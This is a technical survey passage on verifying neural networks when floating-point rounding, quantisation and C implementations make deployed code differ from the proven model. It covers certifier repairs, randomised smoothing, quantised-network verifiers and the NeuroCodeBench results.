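A Lipschitz constant for the program itself, rounding included, can be far larger than the constant for the exact function, because rounding makes the output change in steps. In 32-bit arithmetic, the toy classifier's sum, 2^24 + x − 2^24 from left to right, is 0 when x = 1 and 2 when x is the next representable number. The result changes by 2 when the input changes by 2^-23, so any constant for the computed sum must be at least 2^24, or about 17 million. The exact sum equals x, so its constant is 1.

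Murray therefore keeps the constant for the exact-arithmetic model and separately bounds how far the rounded margin can be from the exact one. Let x' be any input within ε of x. The argument has three steps:

1. The rounded margin at x' is at least the exact margin at x' minus an error E_ball.
2. The exact margin at x' is at least the exact margin at x minus L × ε.
3. The exact margin at x is at least the rounded margin at x minus an error E_centre.

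The network is then robust in floating point if, for every competing class,

rounded margin at x − L × ε − E_centre − E_ball > 0.

E_ball has to cover every representable input in the ball, meaning every one within ε of x. To find it, the certifier computes two numbers for each layer. The first, r, is an upper limit on the length of the layer's exact output, treated as a vector. The second, D, is an upper limit on the distance between the exact and rounded outputs. Before the first layer, r is ‖x‖ + ε and D is 0, because the machine receives its input exactly. For a ReLU layer with weights W and biases b, the new values are

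r_new = ‖W‖ r + ‖b‖

D_new = ‖W‖ D + κ ‖|W|‖ (r + D) + u‖b‖ + a tiny term.

Here |W| is the weight matrix with every minus sign removed, and u is the largest relative error of one operation. For a layer with n inputs, κ is (1 + u)^(n+1) − 1, or roughly (n + 1)u. The first part of D_new is the error from earlier layers, amplified by this layer. The next two parts are new errors from the products, sums and biases. The tiny term covers results too close to zero for the format's normal precision. The formula uses |W| because rounding errors can add up even when the terms of a sum cancel.

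This bound holds for every order of addition, like the general bound for a sum. At the last layer, the certifier makes a similar calculation for two rows of weights. It adds their errors because the machine rounds the two scores separately. E_centre comes from the same calculation with ε set to 0.

For the two-input network at ε = 0.5, 32-bit arithmetic gives an E_centre of about 0.0000011 and an E_ball of about 0.0000016. The margin exceeds L × ε by 0.086, far more than either value, so the certificate still holds.

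None of this is valid if a result exceeds the largest number in the format, F_max, which is about 3.4 × 10^38 at 32 bits but only 65,504 at 16 bits. The certifier therefore checks each layer for overflow. If s is the length of the layer's longest row of weights, the layer passes when

s (r + D)(1 + γ) + (largest bias) + (a tiny term) < F_max,

where r and D come from the previous layer and γ is (1 + u)^n − 1. A second check ensures that no single product can reach F_max. The certifier has to alternate between the two calculations: the overflow check uses the previous layer's D, and the next D is valid only if the check passes.

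The repaired certifier rejected every false certificate from both searches. On the altered networks, it certified nothing at the standard radii, so it also rejected thousands of certificates that nobody had shown to be false.

### What the repair costs

Murray tested the repair on the three image networks and three new ones. One of the new networks handles HIGGS, a physics task with 28 measurements per example, and the other two recognise handwritten characters from EMNIST. The standard version uses the worst-case bounds above. A second version also runs the network in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment. It tightens r using the measured size of each layer's output, and tightens E_centre using the measured difference between the two runs.

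| Network | Certified, rounding ignored | Certified, standard repair | Certified, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS, 1,024 neurons per layer | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

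In the MNIST row, the repair proves that rounding doesn't matter for 95.50% of the test images, which no search for counterexamples could establish.

On CIFAR-10, the standard repair loses more than half the certificates. The 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers but loses only 1.16 points, so network size doesn't explain the loss. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, which makes its vector long, and the error bound grows with that length. The standard radius is also smaller for CIFAR-10. On average, the allowance for rounding is slightly larger than L × ε, the allowance for the change to the image. The measurements recover about half the loss, which suggests that much of it comes from the worst-case bounds rather than actual rounding errors.

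The repaired certifier certifies nothing at 16 bits. The CIFAR-10 network has 3,072 inputs (n), and each operation has a relative error of 2^-11 (u). Because n × u is 1.5, the bounds are useless and the certifier does not process the network.

The repair also makes the constants much faster to compute. Murray runs the main part of Gram iteration in 64-bit arithmetic, with a proven bound on its rounding error, and keeps exact fractions for almost everything else. Computing the constants for CIFAR-10 takes 19.5 seconds. Checking each image then takes between 2 and 16 milliseconds on a laptop.

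### The comparison with ERAN

GPUPoly, the verifier that widens each product to allow for the network's rounding, is part of ERAN, a verification toolkit from ETH Zürich. The allowance is for the precision GPUPoly itself computes in. ERAN's standard interface always gives GPUPoly 64-bit numbers, so the certificate is for a 64-bit execution even if the deployed network uses 32 bits, and a user could easily miss this difference.

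GPUPoly's own rounding ruins most results in its 32-bit mode, so Murray modified the tool to compute in 64 bits and widen each product by the possible 32-bit error. This favors ERAN, because the modified version doesn't fully account for 32-bit errors in the additions. The table gives the share of test images that were both correctly classified and certified. The repaired test includes the 64-bit measurements.

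| Network | Margin test, rounding ignored | Repaired margin test | ERAN, rounding ignored | ERAN, modified for 32 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.31% | 97.09% | 96.73% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 79.08% | 49.43% | 17.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 27.52% | 41.26% | 3.00% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37% | 75.01% | 74.46% | 52.13% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25% | 70.06% | 54.54% | 0.69% |

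On CIFAR-10, ERAN has a higher certified accuracy than the margin test when rounding is ignored, but it loses over nine tenths of that accuracy once it allows for 32-bit rounding. ERAN adds a rounding allowance to every product, and these allowances build up as it works back through the layers, whereas the margin test subtracts a single total at the end. The margin test was also at least eleven times faster, even though it ran on a laptop and ERAN used a data-centre GPU.

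The two tools certify slightly different properties. ERAN limits the change to each pixel separately, and Murray chose limits that keep every image ERAN allows inside the margin test's ball, so ERAN had the easier task. But all five networks were trained to have small Lipschitz constants, which favours the margin test. The results don't show how the tools would compare on networks trained in other ways.

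### What Murray's proof leaves out

The Rocq proof assistant has checked the mathematics behind the repair, apart from ten basic properties of the operator norm and the standard axioms of Rocq's library. The certifier that people would run is about 2,000 lines of Python, which nobody has proved correct. Murray checked its floating-point parts by hand and found that its exact-arithmetic core gave the same outputs as the Dafny certifier on the three original networks. The new certifier's code therefore comes with less assurance than the old certifier's code, which Dafny verified.

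The Rocq proof also assumes that the machine keeps very small results, which TensorFlow replaces with zero at 32 and 64 bits. The experiments therefore used a simple single-threaded program in the numerical library NumPy. A separate pen-and-paper argument extends the bounds to TensorFlow's behaviour by adding terms of around 10^-38 at 32 bits. The Rocq proof assumes one fixed order of addition, although the textbook bound behind it holds for any order.

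The repair covers networks of fully connected layers with ReLU. Murray expects it to extend to convolutions computed in the ordinary way. Skip connections and activations that introduce rounding error, such as the sigmoid, would need an extra error term. Fused operations, specialised hardware routines, and chips that multiply in 16 bits and add in 32 are left for later work. Such chips are common in machine learning, and extending the theory to them could make low-precision certificates useful again.

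### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing is a different kind of certification, used for networks too large for most other methods. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the network on each, and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class has probability of at least p, a 2019 theorem by Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter guarantees that the most common answer stays the same within a radius of

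σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative probability. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 1.16. A program can only estimate p from samples, so it uses a cautious lower bound and accepts a small probability of error, typically 0.1%.

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic. Jin and colleagues attacked smoothed digit classifiers and reported success on up to 21.11% of certified images. Voráček and Hein could not reproduce the result and suspect that it was due to chance. The certificate concerns the true majority over all possible noise, but the attack counted a success whenever the majority in one finite set of noise samples went the other way, and it tried up to 1,000 candidates per image. The published figures fit this explanation, since the highest rate came when each vote used only 100 samples, and it fell to 4.79% with 10,000. Jin and colleagues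 list their lack of a sampling-error analysis as a limitation.

Voráček and Hein give much stronger evidence with a classifier that takes a single input x. The classifier subtracts a = 210/255 from x, adds it back, and returns class 1 if the result equals x. In exact arithmetic, the answer is always class 1. In floating point, adding noise to a rounds off some of the noise's last digits, and the classifier can detect this. Around a, it returned class 1 for practically every noisy sample, which gave a certified radius of 1.26. Around 0, which is 0.82 away from a, it returned class 1 for 46% of samples, so the majority class changed within the certified radius.

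The rounding errors are around 10^-8, but the certified radius is too large by more than 0.4. Smoothing makes no assumption about how sharply the underlying network can respond to a small change, so a tiny error can change the answer completely. The argument about small Lipschitz constants doesn't help here, because for the deep networks that people usually smooth, Voráček and Hein put the bound on the constant from multiplying operator norms at between 10^30 and 10^130.

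They extended the trick to images by building a classifier for two groups of CIFAR-10 classes. It received certificates with a radius of 3 for all 1,000 test images they used, although each had a misclassified neighbour within a distance of 1. A dishonest supplier who knew the test images could combine such a classifier with a normal network to make one that behaves normally on other images but receives false certificates of high robustness on the test.

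Their correction removes the traces that rounding leaves in the noisy image by giving the network only pixels rounded to multiples of 1/255. The program calculates the probability of each possible pixel value to high precision and draws the rounded values directly using random 64-bit integers, instead of generating continuous noise and then rounding it. The only assumption about randomness is access to fair coin tosses. With this method, the one-input example gets a radius of 0.6, which no longer reaches the point at 0.82.

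On ordinary CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, the corrected certificates were almost the same as the standard ones. The time per CIFAR-10 image rose from 9.82 to 9.87 seconds when the program reused the same noise for every image, and to 31.70 seconds when it didn't. Reusing noise keeps each certificate valid, but one bad noise sample can then affect many images.

The corrected method needs no bound on the network's own rounding, because the theorem treats the network as a black box and the samples come from the code that actually runs. The certificate therefore applies to the deployed network if that network computes the same function as the one sampled, and if its output for one image doesn't depend on other images it has processed.

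## Networks converted to small integers after verification

Quantisation converts a trained network's numbers to a smaller format, often 8-bit integers, to save memory, time and power, so that a phone or a car can run a network that would otherwise be too demanding. But it adds much larger rounding errors than ordinary computer arithmetic does, so the deployed network computes a noticeably different function from the one the proof covers.

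### One neuron by hand

A quantised layer has a step size for its inputs, another for its weights, and a limited range of integers, such as 0 to 15 for 4 bits. The calculation has five steps:

1. *Scale:* divide each input and each weight by its step size.
2. *Round* the results to integers.
3. *Clip:* replace any integer outside the range with the nearest end of the range.
4. *Multiply* the integer inputs by the integer weights and add up the products.
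5. *Rescale:* multiply the sum by both step sizes to return to the original units.

*Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2025) gives an example of a small classifier whose answer changes after this conversion. When one of its two inputs is held at 0, class A's score depends on the other input, x, and equals max(0, 0.9x − 0.63), while class B's score is always 0.01. In exact arithmetic, the network satisfies the property that it chooses B for every x from 0 to 0.71, because A's score never exceeds 0.009 in that range.

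The 4-bit version uses a step of 1/15 for everything except the biases, which stay as they are. At x = 0.71:

- Scaling turns the input into 10.65 and the weight into 13.5.
- Rounding gives 11 and 14. Both are between 0 and 15, so clipping changes nothing.
- The product is 154.
- Rescaling gives 154/225, or about 0.684, and adding the bias leaves 0.054.

The next layer rounds 0.054 to one step, 0.067, which is greater than B's 0.01. The same happens for every x above 0.7, so the property fails. Rounding the weight and rounding the input each cause about half of the error.

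Rounding changes a number by at most half a step, but clipping can change it by much more. In another of their examples, 8-bit integers with a step of 0.1 cover the values from −1 to 24.5. Rounding changes 3.75 to 3.8, and clipping changes 30 to 24.5.

### More bits don't always help

Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020), in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, presented the first complete verifier for networks quantised to several bits. They write the whole network as a logic formula about bit vectors, which are fixed-length strings of 0s and 1s. If the format has F bits after the binary point, the formula describes each neuron like this:

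- s = w_1·x_1 + … + w_k·x_k
- t = s shifted right by F bits, plus the bias
- output = t, clipped to lie between 0 and a fixed cap

As in Reluplex, the formula also includes the limits on the input and the negation of the property. The solver Boolector then searches for a counterexample.

Long sums were the main obstacle. When the formula added the products one after another, as a device would, Boolector ran out of time on every network above 6 bits. Giacobbe and colleagues regrouped each sum by repeatedly splitting it in half, which is valid because grouping doesn't change an integer sum. At 6 bits, the median time per image fell from 3 hours 25 minutes to 18 minutes, and 10-bit networks became feasible at about nine hours per image.

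They also show that extra precision can move a result away from the exact answer before moving it closer. One score in their example comes from halving the input, subtracting the result from 1 and multiplying by 3/2. For an input of 3/2, with extra digits cut off after each step:

| Bits after the binary point | Half the input | 1 minus that | Times 3/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
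| 2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| Exact | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/8 |

The 2-bit version has the lowest of the four scores. With a suitable second score, the 1-bit and 3-bit versions are robust for inputs within 1 of 3/2, but the 2-bit version isn't. Around another input, only the 2-bit version is robust.

To see how often quantisation changes a verdict, Giacobbe and colleagues trained an MNIST classifier with 890 neurons and compared Reluplex's verdicts on the exact-arithmetic model with their own verdicts on five quantised versions. The comparison covers the 244 images for which every method reached a verdict.

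| Bits | Robust in exact arithmetic, vulnerable when quantised | Vulnerable in exact arithmetic, robust when quantised |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25.0% | 3.3% |
| 7 | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| 8 | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| 9 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.4% |

A proof about the original network would have been wrong about the quantized one for a quarter of the images at 6 bits and for one image at 10 bits. The share of robust images rose with precision, from 69.7% at 6 bits to 91.4% at 9 and 10 bits, but some images were robust at 7 bits and vulnerable at 9 and 10. A certificate for one bit width therefore doesn't guarantee that the same image is robust at another.

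Accuracy tests can miss the effects of quantisation too. Giacobbe and colleagues trained a network to predict students' maths scores and computed the largest possible difference in predicted score between two students who differ only in gender. This difference was 15 points at 10 bits and 22 points at 6 bits, although the average test error hardly changed.

### Whether integers make verification harder

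Verifying a real-valued ReLU network is NP-complete. Roughly, this means that a counterexample may be hard to find, but if one exists, there is a short proof that it does. A list of which ReLUs are active is enough for this proof, because the rest of the problem is then linear.

Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) proved in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* that bit-exact verification can be PSPACE-hard. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, and most experts believe that it is larger than NP. Their proof uses numbers that are far wider than the descriptions of their widths. Writing "1,048,576 bits" takes seven digits, but a neuron of that width holds over a million bits, so a counterexample may be far too long to serve as the short evidence that NP requires. Each bit position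 can also stand for a different scenario, so one neuron can hold an entire truth table, and the network can encode statements of the form "for every a there is a b such that for every c…". Deciding whether such statements are true is the standard hard problem in PSPACE.

Henzinger and colleagues took this as evidence that quantised networks are harder to verify than real-valued ones. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, argue that readers have misunderstood the result. They show that the problem stays NP-complete when the property consists of linear inequalities. It also stays NP-complete for properties about individual bits if the network's weights are already in the final format, since the weights then take up as much space as the neurons' values. They attribute the extra difficulty to the richer language for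 properties, but by their own results it also requires the bit width to be given only as a number.

This theory gives no reason to expect an ordinary robustness query to be harder for an 8-bit network. In practice, the integer version is still awkward to verify. A ReLU has two linear pieces, whereas Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen count 2^8 for its 8-bit counterpart, and linear programming works badly on a function with so many small steps.

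Henzinger and colleagues made Boolector much faster with three changes to the formula. They computed a range for each neuron, which let them remove cases of the clipping rule that could never occur and give each variable only as many bits as its range needed. They also reused multiplications, for example by shifting the bits of 3x one place to get 6x.

The test network had 52,650 weights and biases and used 6 bits. On MNIST, the median time for the cases that finished fell from 8,803 seconds to 5. Part of this reduction came from a newer solver inside Boolector, which alone reduced the time to 2,798 seconds. When each pixel could change by up to 4 of its 255 levels, the new method settled 54 images and the old one settled 1, even with the newer solver. Of the three changes, removing impossible clipping cases had the largest effect. Without it, the number of settled MNIST cases fell from 318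 to 88, while switching off either of the other two reduced the number by at most three.

### Where order stops mattering, and where it comes back

The sum that broke the toy classifier, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, equals 1 in 32-bit integers when added in any order. Integer addition is exact as long as the result fits, so a verifier doesn't have to model how a library groups its sums.

The register width needed to prevent overflow is easy to calculate in advance. According to Henzinger and colleagues, safely adding n products of two k-bit numbers takes 2k + log₂(n) + 1 bits. A 32-bit register can therefore hold the sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers, but the formula doesn't guarantee that it can hold sums of products of 16-bit numbers. Verifiers usually assume that overflow won't happen. Giacobbe and colleagues give every variable enough bits to prevent it, as does *Neural Model Checking* (2024).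 For the proof to hold on the deployed chip, the chip must have enough bits too.

Overflow partway through a sum is harmless if values wrap around and the final result fits. In the usual representation of signed 8-bit integers, adding 1 to 127 gives −128. The sum 100 + 100 − 100 then goes from 100 to −56 and back to 100, which is correct. Lohar, Jeangoudoux and colleagues (2023) rely on this property in *Sound Mixed Fixed-Point Quantization of Neural Networks*. But hardware can also saturate, meaning that it stops at the largest value. The same sum then goes from 100 to 127 to 27, while subtracting first gives 100, so the result depends on the order of operations.

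The rounding rule can also change the network's output. In the 4-bit classifier, an input of exactly 0.7 scales to 10.5. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen round this up to 11, and the network chooses A. The usual floating-point rule for ties rounds it to 10, and the network chooses B, as the original network does.

Giacobbe and colleagues give two different rounding rules in the same paper. They describe rounding as cutting off the fraction, so −3/2 becomes −1, but their formula uses a right shift, which rounds down and gives −2. If the bias is 2, the neuron outputs 1 under the first rule and 0 under the second.

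The answer can also depend on when a device rounds. Adding 1/2 and 1/2 and then rounding down gives 1, but rounding each term down before adding gives 0.

### Generating code with a proven error

Engineers can bound how far a quantised network can deviate from the exact-arithmetic model instead of verifying the quantised network from scratch. *Fixed-Point Code Synthesis For Neural Networks* (2022) derives such a bound for every neuron. Aster, a tool by Lohar and colleagues, takes a network, its input ranges and a maximum output error, and chooses the number of bits for each operation.

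Aster first uses interval arithmetic to find how many bits each value needs before the binary point. For the bits after the point, it tracks the error e_i after layer i:

e_i ≤ S_i·e_(i−1) + 2^(−p_i) + 2^(−q_i).

S_i is the largest sum of absolute incoming weights for any neuron in the layer, and p_i and q_i are the numbers of fractional bits that Aster keeps after the weighted sum and after adding the bias. Suppose a two-layer network receives exact inputs and its second layer has one neuron with weights 0.1 and 0.2. With 5 fractional bits everywhere, the first layer's error is at most 1/16 and the final error is at most 0.3/16 + 1/16, or about 0.081, which is within a limit of 0.1. With 4 bits, the bound on the final error is about 0.163, which exceeds the limit.

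A solver searches for the most efficient combination that meets the error limit without overflow, and Aster then writes C code for Xilinx's FPGA compiler. For a car controller with 500 hidden neurons and an allowed error of 0.001, the search took under 50 seconds. Daisy, the tool that generated code for the VerticalCAS networks, needed more than 2.7 hours. Aster's circuit ran in 27 clock cycles, compared with 178 for Daisy's.

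Lohar and colleagues tried Aster on 18 controllers, the largest with 44,545 weights and biases. It found a solution for 15 of them. In the other three, the computed ranges grew to around a billion, which left too few bits for the fractions. For one of these, slightly narrowing the range of a single input fixed the problem.

The result is a guaranteed bound Δ on the difference between the exact-arithmetic model and the generated code, so an ordinary proof about the model also holds for the code if its margin is large enough. Lohar and colleagues used the SCIP solver because Gurobi and CPLEX tolerate errors of up to about one millionth, which is too coarse for the rounding errors they needed to control.

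### Verifiers from 2025 and 2026

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen check whether a quantised classifier agrees with the original on every possible input, without requiring either to be robust. For each class, their tool CoMPAQt computes a bound on how far that class can lead in the quantised network while the original still outputs another. The device runs the 8-bit network first. If the winning class leads by more than its bound, the answer is guaranteed to match the original's. Otherwise the device runs the 12-bit network, then the 16-bit one, then the original.

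On average, the 8-bit bounds guaranteed agreement for only 54.7% of test inputs, compared with 99.2% at 16 bits. In practice, the 8-bit networks agreed with the originals on at least 96.8% of inputs, so the bounds greatly underestimated agreement. Even with the repeat runs, the scheme cut the resources needed for multiplication by a factor of 3.8.

In 10,000 simulated encounters with small ACAS Xu networks, CoMPAQt's choices always matched the original flight path. Without CoMPAQt, the average difference from that path was 4,669 feet at 16 bits, 72,104 feet at 8 bits and 1,295,527 feet at 4 bits. The last figure is more than two paths could diverge in a 300-second flight at 1,200 feet per second, so these numbers probably add up differences over time.

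CoMPAQt's guarantee has the same weaknesses as earlier ones. CoMPAQt treats the original "floating-point" network as a function on real numbers. It also extends MIPVerify and uses Gurobi, the combination that Jia and Rinard, and also Zombori and colleagues, showed could return false proofs.

Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, bound the difference between the original and quantized networks' outputs for inputs near a given point. They represent all neurons' possible values with shared error terms, which preserves some of the dependencies between neurons that plain intervals lose, and they treat rounding and clipping as one operation to avoid adding two separate errors. On ACAS Xu networks, the more precise version of their method gave bounds 70% to 85% narrower than those of an earlier tool, QEBVerif, for the two smallest input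 regions, but QEBVerif's bounds were narrower for larger regions. The simpler version was nearly 300 times faster than QEBVerif on average.

All of these methods assume that the weights in memory don't change. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) drop that assumption in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*. An attacker can sometimes flip a bit by repeatedly reading neighbouring rows of memory, a technique called Rowhammer. Flipping the first bit of an 8-bit weight of 85 changes it to −43.

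BFAVerifier, a tool by Zhang and colleagues, replaces a weight with the range of values it could take after a bit flip and propagates bounds through the network. If this is inconclusive, it passes an exact version of the problem to the solver Gurobi. The first stage was up to 30 times faster than checking every possible flip separately. Zhang and colleagues tested networks with 30 to 5,120 hidden neurons and up to four flipped bits, and proved most of the ordinary networks safe from such attacks. By default, the tool assumes that only one weight or bias can change. The network converts its stored integers back to floating point before computing, so the proof covers the memory fault but not the rounding that follows.

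### How closely the models match a chip

| Work | Largest network | Arithmetic it models |
|---|---|---|
| Giacobbe and colleagues | 2,238 neurons at 6 bits, 890 at 10 bits | integers only, no overflow |
| Henzinger and colleagues | 52,650 weights and biases at 6 bits | integers only, no overflow |
| Lohar and colleagues | 44,545 weights and biases | fixed point, as in the generated code |
| Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen | two hidden layers of 50 neurons, or a small convolutional network | integer inputs and weights, other steps in real numbers |
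| Zhang and colleagues | 5,120 hidden neurons | integers in memory, real-number computation |

Henzinger et al. and Zhang et al. both mention Tesla's 8-bit driving hardware as a reason for their work, but neither group models it. Giacobbe et al. follow the general approach of TensorFlow Lite, a runtime for phones and embedded devices. They write that their equations exactly represent execution on integer hardware, but they report no bit-by-bit comparison with a device.

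Their equations also use only powers of two as step sizes, so rescaling is a bit shift. With a step such as 1/15, an integer-only device has to multiply and round to rescale, and a bit-exact model would have to include that rounding. Aster comes closest to a named target because it produces the code that Xilinx's compiler turns into a circuit, but the guarantee still depends on that compiler.

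## Verifying the C code of a network

Cordeiro and colleagues see two ways to close the implementation gap. The more direct one is to verify the program itself with software verifiers, which were built for ordinary software. These tools read source code, usually in C, and try to prove that no run of the program can break a stated rule. They model the details that an ONNX file leaves open: how many bits each variable has, the order in which the program adds, where each array ends, and which library functions it calls. They can also look for faults that a mathematical function can't have, such as reading past the end of an array.

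### From a network to an assertion

The toy classifier from the first section fits in five lines of C:

```
float x = __VERIFIER_nondet_float();
__VERIFIER_assume(x >= 0.75f && x <= 1.75f);
float a = 16777216.0f + x - 16777216.0f;
float b = 0.5f;
__VERIFIER_assert(a > b);
```

The first line lets x be any 32-bit value, and the second discards values outside the permitted range. The last line states the property that class A must score higher than class B. C groups the sum from left to right, so the file fixes the order of addition, which ONNX does not specify. The correct verdict is "violated", because x = 0.75 is a counterexample.

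For a real network, a conversion tool writes the C code, with the weights as long lists of constants. Manino, Menezes and colleagues (2023) used two such tools in *NeuroCodeBench*, onnx2c and keras2c, which target microcontrollers. They avoided PyTorch and TensorFlow because those libraries mix several languages, which suits testing but not automated proof. A short main program replaces the VNN-LIB file, stating the input limits as assumptions and the output condition as an assertion.

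CBMC and ESBMC, two of the best-known software verifiers, use bounded model checking. They unroll the program's loops, translate every operation into constraints on individual bits, and use a solver to check whether an assertion in the program can fail. Giacobbe and colleagues used a similar method for integer networks. For a floating-point multiplication, the constraints must also describe the exponents and rounding, which takes thousands of logical operations, whereas a verifier that works in real numbers represents multiplication by a weight as a single linear term.

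Converting a network to C can alone change a verification verdict. In a 2023 talk, Manino and colleagues discussed a small robot network from the 2022 network verification competition. Five verifiers, including α,β-CROWN and Marabou, had each returned a counterexample to one of its properties. When Manino and colleagues ran the C version on those five inputs, none violated the property.

### A function that should never decrease

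SoftSign is an activation function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1:

softsign(x) = x / (1 + |x|).

The slope of the softsign function is 1/(1 + |x|)², which is always positive, so the function never decreases over the real numbers. The obvious C version, `x / (1.0f + fabsf(x))`, sometimes returns a smaller result for a larger `x` because of rounding.

The problem starts when x is just above 15, because 1 + x is then greater than 16. Just below 16, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are s = 2^-20 apart, or about a millionth. Above 16 the spacing is 2s, so half of the possible values of 1 + x fall halfway between two representable numbers. The tie rule rounds some of these down and others up. The final division rounds again, to a multiple of t = 2^-24.

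| x | 1 + x, exact | 1 + x, rounded | Computed softsign(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 16 | 16 | 0.9375 |
| 15 + s | 16 + s | 16 | 0.9375 + t |
| 15 + 2s | 16 + 2s | 16 + 2s | 0.9375 |
| 15 + 3s | 16 + 3s | 16 + 4s | 0.9375 − t |

In the last row, x is about 15.000003, and the output is lower than at 15. Manino and colleagues give another pair of inputs at larger x, where the output falls from 0.93750012 to 0.9375 as x rises from 15.0000124 to 15.0000219.

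A drop of a ten-millionth rarely matters in practice, but because of it, a proof that SoftSign never decreases does not hold for the code. The same line of C has a worse problem when its input is minus infinity. The mathematical function approaches −1 there, but the program divides minus infinity by infinity and gets NaN, the floating-point value for "not a number". Every ordering comparison with NaN is false, so an assertion like a > b fails if either value is NaN.

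### How NeuroCodeBench knows the right answers

NeuroCodeBench is a set of C programs for testing software verifiers on network code. It grew from 607 tasks in the first version to 912 in version 2.0, which range from single mathematical functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. The project's public repository, emanino's *NeuroCodeBench 2.0*, lists 450 tasks where the property holds and 462 where it doesn't.

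| Category | Holds | Violated | Average tool correct | Average tool wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural layers | 43 | 43 | 42% | 4% |
| Activation functions | 44 | 13 | 25% | 16% |
| Mathematical functions | 42 | 16 | 16% | 14% |
| Lipschitz-bounded networks | 54 | 54 | 9.8% | 0% |
| Networks encoding logic formulas | 48 | 48 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| Networks imitating a polynomial | 48 | 48 | 6.6% | 0% |
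| Hopfield networks | 46 | 34 | 5.9% | 3.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 103 | 193 | 3% | 0% |
| Probability density | 22 | 13 | 0% | 0% |

Manino and colleagues established the answers without relying on a software verifier. A function of one 32-bit number has only about 4.3 billion possible inputs, so a computer can try them all. They also tried every input for 16 single-input networks, each trained to imitate a polynomial. For each network, they found the input with the largest error and took a short interval around it. They then wrote six properties with different error limits, of which the network meets three and breaks three.

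Other answers follow from how the network is built. A Hopfield network corrects wrong entries in a pattern of signs. In the networks used here, raising an input never lowers an output, so running the network on the two most extreme inputs gives the range of all the outputs. One answer in the first version was still wrong, because the output was supposed to reach 1 but only came close for some inputs.

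The last two categories in the table come from the network verification competition, and their answers are less certain. For the violated properties, Manino and colleagues ran the competition's counterexamples on the C code and dropped 2 of 208 tasks because no counterexample worked there. For the 125 properties listed as holding, they had no such test and relied on verifiers that reason about real numbers. They acknowledge that these verdicts are not guaranteed for the C code. If a software verifier found a genuine rounding failure in one of these tasks, the benchmark would count the finding as a mistake.

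### Eight verifiers, and two ways to fall short

Manino and colleagues ran eight software verifiers on all 912 tasks, with 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory per task. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the tasks and a wrong one on 3%.

| Verifier | "Holds", correct | "Holds", wrong | "Violated", correct | "Violated", wrong | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
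| CBMC | 66 | 0 | 305 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 76 | 0 | 86 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 44 | 0 | 71 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 24 | 10 | 25 | 0 | 853 |
| CPAchecker | 18 | 0 | 19 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 9 | 0 | 27 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 12 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 6 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 903 |

CBMC produced almost half of all the correct verdicts, but a quarter of its verdicts were wrong. ESBMC gave no wrong verdicts but settled fewer than half as many tasks, running out of time on 539 and out of memory on 211. All of the benchmark's creators work on ESBMC, although they say they treated it as an outside tool and made no changes to it for the experiment.

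CBMC made far more errors than PeSCo, but its errors matter less to someone who wants a proof. They were all false alarms, and its 66 "holds" verdicts were all correct. CBMC also supplies a complete counterexample with each alarm, which a user can check by running the network on it. When Manino and colleagues did this for the false alarms on the logic-formula networks, the outputs satisfied the property. PeSCo's errors were false proofs, which made up ten of its 34 "holds" verdicts, and a user would have no simple way of telling which ones were wrong.

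Almost all wrong verdicts arrived within the first few seconds, whereas correct ones were spread over the whole 15 minutes.

Network size is the main limit. On the Lipschitz-bounded networks, ESBMC settled 16 of 108 tasks. It proved properties only for the narrowest networks, with four neurons per layer and fewer than 80 parameters, and could only find violations in wider ones. On the logic-formula networks, which have at most about 700 parameters, it settled 16 of 96 tasks. Above roughly 6,000 parameters, its memory use drops to almost nothing, probably because it spends the whole 15 minutes translating the program and never reaches the solver.

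CBMC was the only tool to settle any of the reinforcement-learning tasks, whose networks have a few hundred neurons, and its answers were correct on all 80 that it settled.

### Which tanh?

Most of CBMC's false alarms come from the mathematical library. A C program that needs a hyperbolic tangent calls `tanhf`, and the code for that function is in a library outside the file. Without a model of the function, CBMC usually assumed that the call could return any number, sometimes limited to a sensible range such as −1 to 1 for a cosine. It can then find a violation that no real library would produce. 2LS gives up if the program uses any function on a list of mathematical functions.

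The verifier can't look up a single correct result for a math function, because libraries differ. The floating-point standard, IEEE 754, calls for correct rounding, which means returning the representable number closest to the exact value, but the C99 language standard leaves the accuracy of library functions to each implementation. *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Single, Double, Double Extended, and Quadruple Precision* (Gladman, Innocente and colleagues, 2024) opens with a warning that accuracy varies between libraries, between functions in one library, and between ranges of the same function.

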